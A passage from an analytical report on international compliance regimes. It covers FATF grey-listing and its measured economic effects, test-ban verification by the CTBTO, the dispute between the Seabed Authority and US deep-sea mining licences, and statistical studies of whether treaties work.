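In the best-known account of why listing works, *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, the political scientist Julia Morse (2019) argues that banks and investors enforce FATF's rules by moving money away from listed states. Banks in those states then lobby for new laws, according to a UCLA International Institute summary of Morse's later book.

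Morse compared how soon listed and unlisted states made terrorist financing a crime. In one version of the analysis, covering 137 countries, listed states that had not yet criminalized it were about nine times as likely to do so in any given period as unlisted states that had not. In the article's appendix, Morse also reports a stronger effect in countries more closely tied to international markets, as one would expect if governments feared losing foreign money.

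The ninefold difference probably overstates the effect of listing itself. A state on the grey list has already promised in writing to improve its laws, so the comparison is partly between governments that have made such a promise and those that have not. But many listed governments would probably not have promised anything without the prospect of a worse listing.

### Do banks and investors leave?

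The economic harm from listing is harder to measure, because a country with weak financial regulation often has other problems that put off investors. In an International Monetary Fund working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) tried to separate the effect of listing from the effect of these other problems. They used data from 2000 to 2017 on 81 mostly emerging and developing countries, 28 of which had been on the grey list. An algorithm searched 2,842 possible control variables for those that best predicted either capital inflows or grey-listing. They then estimated the effect of listing with these variables held constant.

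Kida and Paetzold found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of quarterly GDP around the time of listing (95% confidence interval 4.6% to 10.5%). The result is large, but it rests on few cases, since listings made up only about 0.7% of the observations. It also depends on the period chosen. When they looked at only one quarter either side of the listing, the fall was 4.8%. Inflows tended to recover after the initial drop.

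A newer estimate is much smaller. In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) found that inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. They also looked for a sudden change on the date FATF published its decision and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. For a country with a quarterly GDP of $10 billion, Kida and Paetzold's main estimate implies a $760 million drop in quarterly inflows, while Lagarda and Verastegui's 1.3% to 2.6% range implies a drop of $130 million to $260 million.

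Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, doubt that the lists cause widespread financial harm. In this and later work, they re-examined Morse's finding that listing cut foreign lending to a country's banks by about 15%. Missing data had reduced the number of listed countries in that analysis from 47 to ten. With all 47 included, the estimated fall was about 2% and no longer statistically significant. They also found no consistent harm to foreign direct investment, portfolio investment or World Bank aid.

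Interviews with specialists who help banks screen customers suggested why. Banks use dozens or even hundreds of lists and buy detailed information on individual clients, so they learn little from a list of countries. A standard questionnaire that large banks use to assess one another has 107 questions, and none of them mentions FATF's lists.

Lagarda and Verastegui's estimate deserves the most weight, because it separates the effect of the announcement from the effect of news that came out during the evaluation. But if banks pull back before the announcement, the estimate misses part of the financial harm. Listing probably does some financial harm to emerging economies, though less than the IMF paper suggests.

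Even a mistaken fear of financial harm can lead to reform. Case-Ruchala and Nance argue that governments change their laws because they and everyone around them believe the lists are costly. In terms of the joining condition, a government acts on the exclusion cost it expects, whatever the true cost. This pressure is fragile, because a government that stays on a list for years without losing much may stop worrying about it.

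### Laws on paper

FATF's critics say it has produced many laws and little else. Nershi (2024) reports in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* that 96% of states comply or largely comply with the recommendation to make money laundering a crime. But leaked documents have shown banks and law firms routinely breaking such laws. When researchers posed as suspicious customers, banks often failed to screen them properly, and banks in wealthy countries were among the worst.

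FATF acknowledges in its official history that many countries took a "tick-box approach". Of the countries it had evaluated by 2019, 44% were doing poorly at stopping criminals from hiding behind companies, and none had achieved the top rating. FATF has responded by rating results and by visiting a country before removing it from the list. Its latest round of evaluations, which began in late 2025, emphasizes results even more.

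But these ratings measure how well a country's authorities do their work, not how much money criminals launder, which nobody knows. In 1998 the head of the IMF suggested that it was probably 2% to 5% of the world's output, a range too wide to show whether laundering has declined since. FATF can point to individual successes, such as Belgium, which set up a special unit against VAT fraud and cut the yearly cost from €1.1 billion to €18.5 million, but that was one country's action against one crime. FATF has achieved nearly universal participation and a good deal of formal compliance, but its effectiveness against money laundering remains unproven.

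### Who pays and who decides

Lagarda and Verastegui found that the loss of inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies. They also found that inflows recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss after a country left the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have cut. A country that completes its action plan therefore still receives less than it did before it was listed, which weakens the reward for reform.

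Charities suffer too, because some banks drop whole groups of customers to avoid the cost of checking them. FATF acknowledges that this practice has suddenly left non-profit organisations without financial services. The practice can also push payments into unregulated channels, where the authorities find them harder to trace. FATF tells banks to judge risks case by case, but a bank loses little by turning a customer away and can be fined for misjudging one it accepts.

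Many poor countries also lack the means to comply. The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* reports that evaluators gave the lowest rating to 84% of the outcomes they assessed in the least developed countries. Chayes and Chayes would recommend helping such countries rather than punishing them. In October 2026 FATF agreed to tailor its assessments to countries with little capacity so they can start with the most important reforms, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026).

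FATF's 40 members write standards for about 200 jurisdictions. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* counted only three places in the Global North on FATF's lists in 2025: Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands. Regional bodies do take part in FATF's work, and FATF has listed some of its own members, including Greece, Argentina and Turkey. But it has never listed a G7 country, despite failings at banks in some of them.

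### What stands in for a treaty

FATF relies on states to make its recommendations binding by writing them into national law. A bank that breaks that law can lose its licence or pay a heavy fine. American law reaches especially far because so much international business uses dollars, and foreign banks generally need an American bank to process their dollar payments. The United States was a founding member, so FATF had this power behind it from the start.

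The recommendations also draw on UN treaties, calling on states to join and apply the 1988 convention against drug trafficking, the 1999 convention on terrorist financing and the 2000 Palermo Convention against organised crime. In October 2026 FATF kept Iran on the black list partly because it considered Iran's reservations to the last two too broad, according to HeadTopics' *FATF Perbarui Daftar Yurisdiksi Berisiko Tinggi Tanpa Perubahan* (2026). In 2019 the Security Council required states to make terrorist financing a crime even when the money has no link to a specific attack, as FATF's standards already recommended.

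FATF therefore shows that a body can work without a founding treaty. It is weaker evidence that a body can work without an underlying treaty, since states had already accepted binding duties on much of what FATF checks. FATF's task is also easier than the IAEA's in one respect, because its evaluators can read a country's banking laws and question its officials, while nuclear inspectors may have to find a plant that the government is hiding.

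FATF's pressure has worked least well on states with little left to lose. FATF calls on all countries to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, such as barring Iranian and North Korean banks from opening branches. But sanctions had already cut both states off from most international banking, and Iran still has not completed most of the action plan it agreed to in 2016.

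## The nuclear test ban and the deep seabed: agencies that key states have not joined

FATF's founders included most of the main banking centres, so its rules were influential from the start. Two other agencies lack some of the states that matter most to their work. One exists to verify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force because nine states with nuclear technology have not ratified it. The other, the International Seabed Authority, controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction. The United States never joined the Authority and is now preparing to license mining in that area itself.

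### Forty-four vetoes

The test-ban treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996. Each party promises not to carry out any nuclear explosion and to prevent any on territory it controls. The treaty also establishes the agency that would verify the ban. The treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 states named in it have ratified it. According to Reaching Critical Will's *The comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*, these are the states that had nuclear research or power reactors during the negotiations.

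By the end of August 2026, 179 states had ratified the treaty, as The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports. Nine of the 44 had still not ratified it, including seven of the world's nine nuclear-armed states.

| State | Position | Main reason for staying out |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed | The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 |
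| China | Signed | Probably waiting for the United States |
| Russia | Signed; revoked its ratification in 2023 | Wants the same freedom as the United States |
| Israel | Signed | Doubts about inspections and its neighbours' compliance |
| Egypt | Signed | Israel remains outside the NPT |
| Iran | Signed | Objects to the treaty's grouping of Israel with Middle Eastern states |
| India | Not signed | The treaty set no timetable for nuclear disarmament |
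| Pakistan | Not signed | Will not commit itself before India |
| North Korea | Not signed | Wanted to test, and has done so six times |

The Senate voted 48 in favour and 51 against, 19 short of the 67 votes needed. Opponents doubted that anyone could detect small tests, and feared that the United States might need to test its ageing weapons to be sure they worked. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the test ban does not restrict trade with non-parties, so no industry stood to lose exports if the Senate rejected it.

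Russia ratified the treaty in 2000. In November 2023 President Putin signed a law revoking the ratification, to match the position of the United States, though Russia kept its signature and its monitoring stations. Because the treaty was not in force, Russia needed only a national law and a letter to the United Nations. If it had been in force, Russia would have had to give six months' notice under a withdrawal clause much like the NPT's (Peace and Health Blog, 2026).

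### Listening for explosions

The signatories began building the monitoring network without waiting for the treaty to enter into force. In November 1996 they set up a Preparatory Commission, whose staff in Vienna run the network provisionally. The commission already uses the name of the agency the treaty would create, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO). The station numbers below come from the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

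| Type of station | What it detects | Planned | Certified by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Shock waves in the ground | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | Shock waves in the ground, as a supplement | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low-pitched sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and gases | 80 | 73 |

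The stations and 16 supporting laboratories are in 89 countries. The organisation's budget is about $139 million a year, counting a euro as a dollar. Signatories receive the data and can also use them for other purposes, and 22 states have agreements to use them for tsunami warnings.

Countries that have not ratified the treaty still help run the network. In 2025 the CTBTO certified an infrasound station in China, trained station operators at Dubna in Russia, and finished renewing American stations on Guam and Wake Island. These governments get data from the whole world in return for hosting a few instruments, and hosting does not prevent them from testing.

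Shock waves show where an explosion took place and roughly how large it was, but a large chemical explosion produces similar waves. Radioactive xenon leaking from the rock can show that the explosion was nuclear. North Korea's first test, in October 2006, had a yield below 1,000 tonnes of TNT. The monitoring network was still incomplete, but its seismic stations located the explosion, and two weeks later a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada detected xenon consistent with the test. No station detected xenon from the larger test in 2009. A station at Takasaki in Japan detected xenon 55 days after the 2013 test.

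The network located all six North Korean tests, but North Korea announced them itself. A government that wants to hide a test can make it small and set it off in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock waves, a technique called decoupling. The network was designed to detect unmuffled explosions of about 1,000 tonnes, and it can often detect smaller ones. In March 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US State Department's senior arms control official, told senators that China had carried out secret tests in the "hundreds of tons". China denies testing. Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, says the network can detect even a relatively small explosion anywhere, but a muffled one of that size might escape it. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment meant to make such tests easier to detect.

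Inspectors at the site would have the best chance of settling this kind of dispute. If the treaty were in force, any party could request a search of up to 1,000 square kilometres, and inspectors could go in if 30 of the 51 members of the agency's Executive Council agreed. That is harder than starting an OPCW challenge inspection, which needs no vote in favour. For now, the CTBTO has no right to inspect a suspected test site in any country and can only prepare. It had 96 trainee inspectors in 2025, with another 140 people on its roster, and planned a full exercise in Namibia for 2026, the first since 2014. It also cannot rule that a state has carried out a nuclear test. It gives its data to governments, which draw their own conclusions, and this would not change if the treaty entered into force.

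### Threats to test again

In October 2025, just before meeting President Xi, President Trump ordered the Defense Department to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Russia's deputy foreign minister replied that Russia would test only if the United States did so first, according to WTOP News' *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). By March 2026 the American government had not decided what the order meant. In testimony reported in The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*, DiNanno did not rule out a return to full underground explosions and said the alleged Chinese tests put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage".

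Floyd warned in April that one country's test would lead others to test too. He suggested that China, Russia and the United States ratify the treaty together, so that none of them would have to move first. But six of the named states would still not have ratified it.

Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the treaty opened for signature and fewer than a dozen afterwards. The treaty did not cause the whole drop, since the Soviet Union held its last test in 1990 and the United States in 1992, and the United States has since spent billions on computer models that reduce its need for tests. France and China provide better evidence of the treaty's effect, since both stopped in 1996, as negotiators were finishing the text. Signatories also have a duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose while they decide whether to ratify it, but a government can end that duty by announcing that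 it will not ratify.

### Strict entry or a lower threshold

The case for requiring all 44 named states to ratify is that a test ban protects its members only if their rivals accept it too. A state that stops testing while its rival continues may fall behind in weapons design. In the 1996 negotiations, Britain, Russia and China wanted to ensure that the ban would bind India, which was outside the NPT. As with the NPT, the rule also let a state ratify early without being bound before its rivals.

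The argument against the rule is that it gives North Korea as much power to block the treaty as the United States has. India and North Korea wanted to keep the option of testing, so they lost nothing if the treaty failed. India had said during the talks that it would not sign, and it resented a clause that pressured it to.

The Chemical Weapons Convention needed only 65 ratifications, from any states, to enter into force. Under that rule the test ban would have taken effect in about 2001, with Russia as a party, and inspectors could have searched Russian sites if the council had agreed. They still could not have searched Chinese sites, and without trade restrictions the treaty would have put little new pressure on China or the United States. Russia might also have refused to ratify a treaty that bound it before the United States. A lower threshold would probably have been better for states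 already willing to accept inspection, but it would not have solved the problem of unwilling states.

Some supporters have looked for a way around the rule. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation once suggested that American ratification might lead China to follow and allow the treaty to take effect provisionally, with inspections. American ratification would still need the Senate's approval. Governments that support the treaty meet every two years to promote ratification. In their 2025 declaration, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) reproduces, they regretted that the nuclear powers had made "no tangible progress" since 2023 and noted that voluntary pauses in testing are neither permanent nor legally binding.

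### The claim to the ocean floor

A government outside the International Seabed Authority can offer companies a competing permit to mine the deep seabed. Lumps called nodules, which contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese, lie on the Pacific floor between Hawaii and Mexico, in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, in force since November 1994, treats the seabed beyond national jurisdiction as the common heritage of humankind, and no state may claim any part of it. Perkins Coie's *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point* (2026) puts this seabed area at around 54% of the world's oceans. The Authority, based in Jamaica, controls all mining there and must share the proceeds fairly.

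A private company needs a contract with the Authority and a member state to sponsor it. An applicant seeking nodules normally has to offer an area large enough for two mines. The Authority then reserves half for developing countries or for the Enterprise, its own mining arm, which has not mined anything yet. By July 2026 the Authority had issued 31 exploration contracts, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). It has not approved any commercial mining, because its members have not agreed on rules for it.

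Many industrial states refused the original 1982 terms, which required mining companies to sell their technology to the Enterprise, capped production to protect mines on land, and let a large majority of parties later rewrite the mining rules for everyone. President Reagan refused to sign. Britain, West Germany and several others had passed their own licensing laws, so companies could choose among national permits.

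In July 1994 states adopted a second agreement that changed these terms. It dropped the forced technology sales and the production cap, and ended members' obligation to finance the Enterprise's first mine. It guaranteed the United States, as the largest economy, a seat on the Authority's 36-member Council if it joined, and let groups of states with major mining interests block decisions there. Germany, Japan and Britain joined within three years. The United States signed the new agreement, but the Senate has never voted on it or on the convention. In 2012, 34 senators said they would vote against the convention, enough to defeat it.

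Poorer states therefore gave up much of the benefit sharing they had won in 1982, and the United States, the member they most wanted, still did not join. The concessions brought most of the competing national licences under the Authority, but the American law remained.

### The American route

Congress had passed that law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, in 1980 as a stopgap while negotiations on the convention continued. It lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to explore and mine the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. For decades hardly anyone used it. In July 2026 NOAA's *Deep Seabed Hard Minerals Mining* listed no mining permits and two exploration licences, which date from 1984 and now belong to Lockheed Martin.

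The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, announced in March 2025 that its American subsidiary would apply under the 1980 law. On 24 April President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to speed up such applications. The company already had exploration contracts with the Authority through two other subsidiaries, sponsored by Nauru (now Naoero) and Tonga. Its first application to NOAA, that April, covered about 25,000 square kilometres. In January 2026 NOAA began letting companies apply for exploration and mining together, and the next day the company filed a new application covering about 65,000 square kilometres. The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) notes that part of this area overlaps with the company's contracts from the Authority. Three other companies have applied for exploration licences in the same zone.

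NOAA found in April 2026 that the application met its information requirements. It now expects to decide by mid-December whether to certify the application, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Even after certification, NOAA would have to publish a draft environmental study, take comments and complete a final version before mining could start, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*. The company expects to have its permit by the end of March 2027.

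Lawsuits could delay it. NOAA has already certified a separate exploration application from the company, and two conservation groups sued on 30 September. They argue that NOAA withheld studies the public had a right to see (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026).

### The Authority's response

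Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's Secretary-General, responded to the company's 2025 announcement by calling any unilateral mining "a violation of international law". Her claim depends on whether the convention's mining rules have become customary law, which can bind states that never joined. The United States accepts much of the convention as customary law but has rejected the mining rules since the 1980s. In July 2026 American officials told the Authority's Council that NOAA had only announced receiving applications and had not yet approved any.

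The Authority has no power over NOAA, but it has contracts with the company's subsidiaries. Its Legal and Technical Commission opened an inquiry into whether the subsidiaries had broken their duty to respect the international rules. They challenged the inquiry's procedure before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, the tribunal that hears such cases, which issued provisional orders (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026*, 2026). In July 2026, while the inquiry was still open, the Council extended the Nauru-sponsored subsidiary's contract. Several members said the extension did not prejudge the inquiry's outcome. Greenpeace warned that companies would take the lack of consequences as permission, and noted that data collected under the Authority's contract had supported the American application.

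The Authority's members also disagree about whether mining should happen. Forty-six countries want a moratorium or a pause, while others complain that the rules are taking too long. The July session ended without agreement on mining rules, and the members gave mining companies provisional observer status, according to blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026). China, whose seabed contractor received an extension at the same session, wants the rules finished. The state-owned Global Times' *ISA moves to challenge US, curb mining race* called the American policy reckless and supported asking the tribunal for an opinion on mining by non-parties. Such an opinion could strengthen the legal case against the American permits, but it would not stop NOAA from issuing them.

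Members could put more pressure on the company through its suppliers and customers. According to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026), The Metals Company may use processing plants outside the United States, and most of the countries that could host them belong to the Authority. The convention bars its parties from recognising rights to seabed minerals acquired outside its rules, so a government could refuse to let nodules mined under such rights be landed or sold in its territory. But the convention has no schedule of trade bans like the Montreal Protocol's, so each government would have to decide for itself whether to risk American retaliation. These refusals would also have little effect if the company processed and sold the metal entirely in the United States.

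### Gathering data and granting permission

Both agencies can do technical work without the United States as a full party. Some of the instruments the CTBTO uses to locate explosions are in countries that have not ratified its treaty. The Authority collects environmental data from its contractors and is drawing up plans to protect parts of the seabed. When states stay out, the agencies have less coverage and less money, but the data they collect are still useful.

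Permission is different because it is worth less to a company that can do without it. Companies wanted an exploration contract from the Authority partly because it seemed to be the only practical way to open a mine. Now a company can get data and experience under that contract and apply to NOAA for the mining permit. The Authority could respond by offering easier terms, but these might leave less for environmental protection or for poorer countries. It could also cancel the contracts of companies that apply elsewhere, but a company close to getting an American permit would have less to lose. The head of the Authority's technical commission reported in July that many contractors were spending far less on exploration than planned and blamed the lack of mining rules.

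The test ban faces a similar danger, although no country can license another to test. Russia has said it will refrain from testing only as long as the United States does, and American officials cite alleged Chinese and Russian tests as a reason to resume American testing. If one of these countries openly tests, the CTBTO will almost certainly detect it, but the evidence could give the others a reason to test too.

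## What the cases share and what statistical studies of treaties find

The United States can stay outside the test ban and the Seabed Authority without losing much. But a country with a chemical industry would lose business if it stayed outside the chemical weapons treaty, as would a country with an international airline if it stayed outside the aviation treaty. The table compares these cases with the others.

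| Case and underlying agreement | Main benefit of joining | Exclusion cost | Who verifies | Who punishes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: NPT | Restraint by neighbours; civilian technology | Most foreign nuclear supply, since 1992 | IAEA | Security Council and individual states | One member left and built the bomb; the treaty's part in this record is disputed |
| Chemical weapons: Chemical Weapons Convention | Restraint by others; help against attack | Trade in listed chemicals | OPCW | Members, by suspending rights; Security Council | Eight states' declared stockpiles destroyed; some weapons stayed hidden |
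| Biological weapons: Biological Weapons Convention | Restraint by others | Almost none | Nobody | Security Council, subject to vetoes | Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme |
| Ozone: Montreal Protocol | Payments to poorer members | Trade in controlled chemicals and products | Governments report; scientists sample the air | Meeting of the parties | 99.5% of the chemicals phased out |
| Aviation safety: Chicago Convention | Other states accept its certificates | Access to foreign airports | ICAO, the FAA and the EU | States with valuable markets | Thailand and others reformed weak regulators |
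| Ship safety: IMO treaties | Ports accept its certificates | Small, since ports apply the rules to all ships | Flag states and port inspectors | Ports | Ports detain dangerous ships; gaps remain at sea |
| Shipping emissions: draft Net-Zero Framework | Money for cleaner ships in poorer countries | Ports could charge its ships anyway | Not settled | Ports, if states adopt it | Postponed after American threats |
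| Money laundering: UN conventions and FATF's recommendations | Standing with foreign banks | Costlier banking, or the fear of it | Evaluators from other governments | Regulators and banks | Many new laws; effect on crime unknown |
| Nuclear tests: test-ban treaty | Restraint by rivals | None | CTBTO | Security Council and individual states | Never in force, though tests are now rare |
| Seabed mining: Law of the Sea | Recognised mining rights | Small for the United States | Seabed Authority | Seabed Authority, by cancelling contracts | No mining rules; United States preparing its own permits |

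The clearest successes are the phase-out of CFCs, the reform of weak aviation regulators and the destruction of declared chemical weapons. In all three, states that stayed out or fell short could lose business, and most of the governments that controlled that business wanted the rules to work. The required changes were also affordable. Industry had found substitutes for CFCs, and the United States had decided to destroy most of its chemical weapons before the convention existed.

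The biological and test-ban treaties impose no trade penalty on outsiders, and the United States can license its own seabed miners. The shipping case suggests that a disadvantage to staying out is not enough. Ports could have charged ships from countries that rejected the carbon price, but the United States was strong enough to threaten the countries that supported it. The disadvantage also does not have to come from trade. West Germany and Japan joined the NPT in the 1970s, when states outside it could still import reactors under limited safeguards.

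Other features vary without any obvious connection to the results. FATF has been effective without a founding treaty, and the Montreal Protocol has been effective without inspectors. The CTBTO has an excellent monitoring network, but its treaty is not in force. Nearly every state belongs to the biological convention, but that has not made it effective. Generous benefit sharing helped bring India into the Montreal Protocol, but the 1982 seabed terms, which were also generous to poorer states, kept industrial states out.

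These ten cases were hand-picked, most of them are famous, and they cannot prove which conditions matter. Even five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, so most combinations do not appear in the table. Several conditions also occur together. The successes combined trade penalties with cheap changes, so Downs, Rocke and Barsoom could reasonably argue that they succeeded mostly because the changes were cheap.

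### Pooling 224 studies

A larger sample can reduce the problem of hand-picked cases. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) brings together the existing statistical research on treaties among more than two countries. The team searched 11 databases and examined 24,096 records to find 224 studies, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They then pooled 82 higher-quality studies. Mathieu Poirier, a team member, explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 gave enough detail to be pooled, and that the analysis covered 53 treaties.

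The studies measured different things, such as child labour and trade flows, so the team converted the results to Z-statistics. A Z-statistic is usually the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. If a treaty appears to cut child labour by 4 percentage points and the standard error is 2, Z is 2, just past the usual threshold for statistical significance. A cut of 0.4 points with a standard error of 0.2 gives the same Z. Pooling Z-statistics therefore helps to establish whether treaties have an effect but is a poor guide to its size.

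The team found that only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. It found no significant overall effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, maritime matters or security. These averages can hide individual successes, such as the Montreal Protocol among environmental treaties.

The team also compared four features of treaty design: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Enforcement means that a court, committee or other authority can impose a penalty, such as a fine or expulsion. Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only one of the four associated with better results. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without it. The review's published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had listed enforcement among the planned comparisons, so the team probably did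 not single it out after seeing the results.

This looks discouraging for inspection agencies, which do much more oversight than enforcement, but penalties can also come from outside the treaty, as they did when other governments acted on ICAO's audit of Thailand. States also do not add enforcement clauses at random. They may accept penalties most readily when they already intend to comply, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is. Or they may add penalties mainly where cheating is most tempting, which would make it look less effective than it is.

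Treaties from smaller negotiating forums tended to do better. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that large groups weaken a text as they accommodate more positions. But like-minded governments may find it easier to meet in small groups, in which case the size of the forum would not be the cause of the better results.

Studies that measured a treaty's effect from its signing found the largest changes, those that measured from ratification found much smaller ones, and those that measured from entry into force found none. The team infers that negotiation and social pressure may matter more than legal obligation. But governments may also change their behaviour early because they expect a binding rule, as some may have done with CFCs. A study that measures from entry into force would miss those changes.

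The review is weakest on the kind of agency that people propose for AI. It covers 53 treaties in six fields, an average of about nine per field, so the security result probably rests on few treaties. A non-significant result can also mean too little data, and Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that researchers have not studied many treaties rigorously enough to demonstrate a benefit. The review compared treaties, so it provides little evidence on what an agency adds to a treaty.

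### Who joins in the first place

Statistical studies of treaties have a more basic problem, called selection. States choose whether to join, and those that join may be the ones that would have behaved well anyway. Suppose that 20 of 100 states want nuclear weapons, and half of those 20 eventually build them. If only the other 80 join a treaty banning the weapons, no member will have them and half of the non-members will, even though the treaty changed no state's behaviour.

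Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as wealth, but a government's intentions are hard to measure. Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, tested how badly this problem can mislead researchers. They took 94 statistical analyses from 16 studies of outcomes with little connection to trade, including torture and literacy. They added a variable to each analysis for whether the country belonged to the WTO or its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT).

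This resembles giving patients a placebo. At the threshold used, membership should have appeared to matter in about 10% of the analyses by chance, but it did so in about 34%. Rates were similarly high for a treaty on trade in endangered species, and one estimate implied that this treaty had cut infant mortality by 8.1%. The usual statistical corrections did not solve the problem and sometimes created new false results.

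Some findings in the Hoffman review look similar. Among its studies of social outcomes, one of the largest improvements was a fall in child labour associated with GATT. Chaudoin and colleagues did not test trade outcomes, so their results do not directly contradict the finding that trade treaties work. But they warn that selection may distort studies of ratification even more than the studies they examined.

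Selection can also make a treaty look worse than it is. The Hoffman review found an association between the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child and increased child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may have signed it for diplomatic credit and faced few consequences for ignoring it.

A treaty may be useful despite evidence of selection. Simmons and Hopkins argue in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can attract states already inclined to comply and still constrain them after they join. A government that means to keep its promise today may be less committed in ten years, or may lose power to one that never liked the treaty.

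### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a test

Scholars have argued at length about selection in the NPT. Danny Bressler's essay for the think tank CSIS, *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, divides them into optimists and pessimists. Pessimists think states join because they have little interest in the bomb. Optimists think membership itself discourages cheating, partly because inspectors may find it. They add that nuclear power companies may press their government to comply so that a dispute doesn't disrupt their business.

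Fuhrmann and Li's *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment* supports the pessimists' premise. It examines the 109 states eligible to join regional treaties that ban nuclear weapons. States with military conflicts or nuclear-related resources, which had more reason or ability to seek the bomb, were less likely to ratify.

Bressler's companion CSIS essay, *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, describes three kinds of NPT member. The first never wanted nuclear weapons. The second wanted them but joined under pressure, or to get nuclear technology, and then found a weapons programme too risky. The third has a new government that wants the bomb but fears that expelling inspectors would reveal its plans. The treaty restrains the second and third kinds but makes no difference to the first. Outsiders cannot reliably tell the three apart, because a government that wants the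 bomb has good reason to hide it.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to reduce this problem in a 2016 study covering 1970 to 2000. They used a statistical model to estimate how likely each country was to ratify the treaty. They then matched members with non-members that were similar in this and other respects, treating each country in each year as a separate observation. For example, a member in 1985 might be compared with a non-member that had seemed about equally likely to join.

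They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year and a member a 1.14% chance. At those rates, about 67 of every 1,000 country-years outside the treaty would include a weapons effort, compared with about 11 of every 1,000 inside it. They also found that members were less likely to acquire the bomb.

Matching works only if the model accounts for how much each government wanted nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge that theirs does so imperfectly. Their sensitivity tests suggest that factors missing from the model would need to have quite a large effect to reverse the result, and CSIS calls the study the most credible statistical answer so far. But secret nuclear ambitions could have a large effect and still be missing from the model.

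Of 13 earlier quantitative studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu summarised, six associated the treaty with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. This tally is weak evidence either way. Few states have ever built nuclear weapons, and historians disagree about when some programmes began or ended, so reclassifying a handful of cases can change a study's conclusion.

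Bressler raises the possibility that no statistical method can identify the treaty's effect. Nobody can assign membership at random or observe a world without the treaty, and the same leaders decide whether to join and whether to seek nuclear weapons. He still thinks the treaty probably restrained some states, partly because inspections produced information that other governments acted on.

That is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but the nearly sixfold gap does not reliably measure the treaty's effect. Comparing members with non-members also does not separate the agency's contribution from the treaty's, because members promised not to build weapons and accepted IAEA safeguards as part of the same bargain.

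### Incentives, institutions and organised interests

Steven Hoffman and John-Arne Røttingen approached the question from the other direction, asking what distinguishes the treaties that seem to work. They reviewed 90 quantitative evaluations and found that treaties consistently shaped economic matters but failed to achieve social progress. From the differences between the two groups they drew three criteria for new treaties:

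- **Incentives:** people with the power to act gain something by acting.
- **Institutions:** some body has the job of putting the rules into effect.
- **Organised interests:** groups push for the treaty during negotiation and ratification, and then for laws to implement it.

The last criterion adds organised domestic interests to the joining condition, which treats a state as if it had a single set of gains and losses. In the US Senate, an organised industry supported the chemical convention, but no such industry supported the test ban. Organised interests can also work against an agency, as The Metals Company does by asking the US government for a permit to mine the international seabed.

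Tam and colleagues applied the criteria to the World Health Organization's voluntary code on recruiting health workers, which met none of the three. They linked this to the code's apparent lack of effect after four years, though the people they surveyed also blamed its non-binding status and competing priorities at home. Hoffman co-wrote the study, so it does not independently confirm the criteria. Trade treaties also differ from human rights treaties in many other ways, including how easily governments can measure results. The criteria are useful for assessing a proposal, but meeting all three does not guarantee success.

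### How agencies survive

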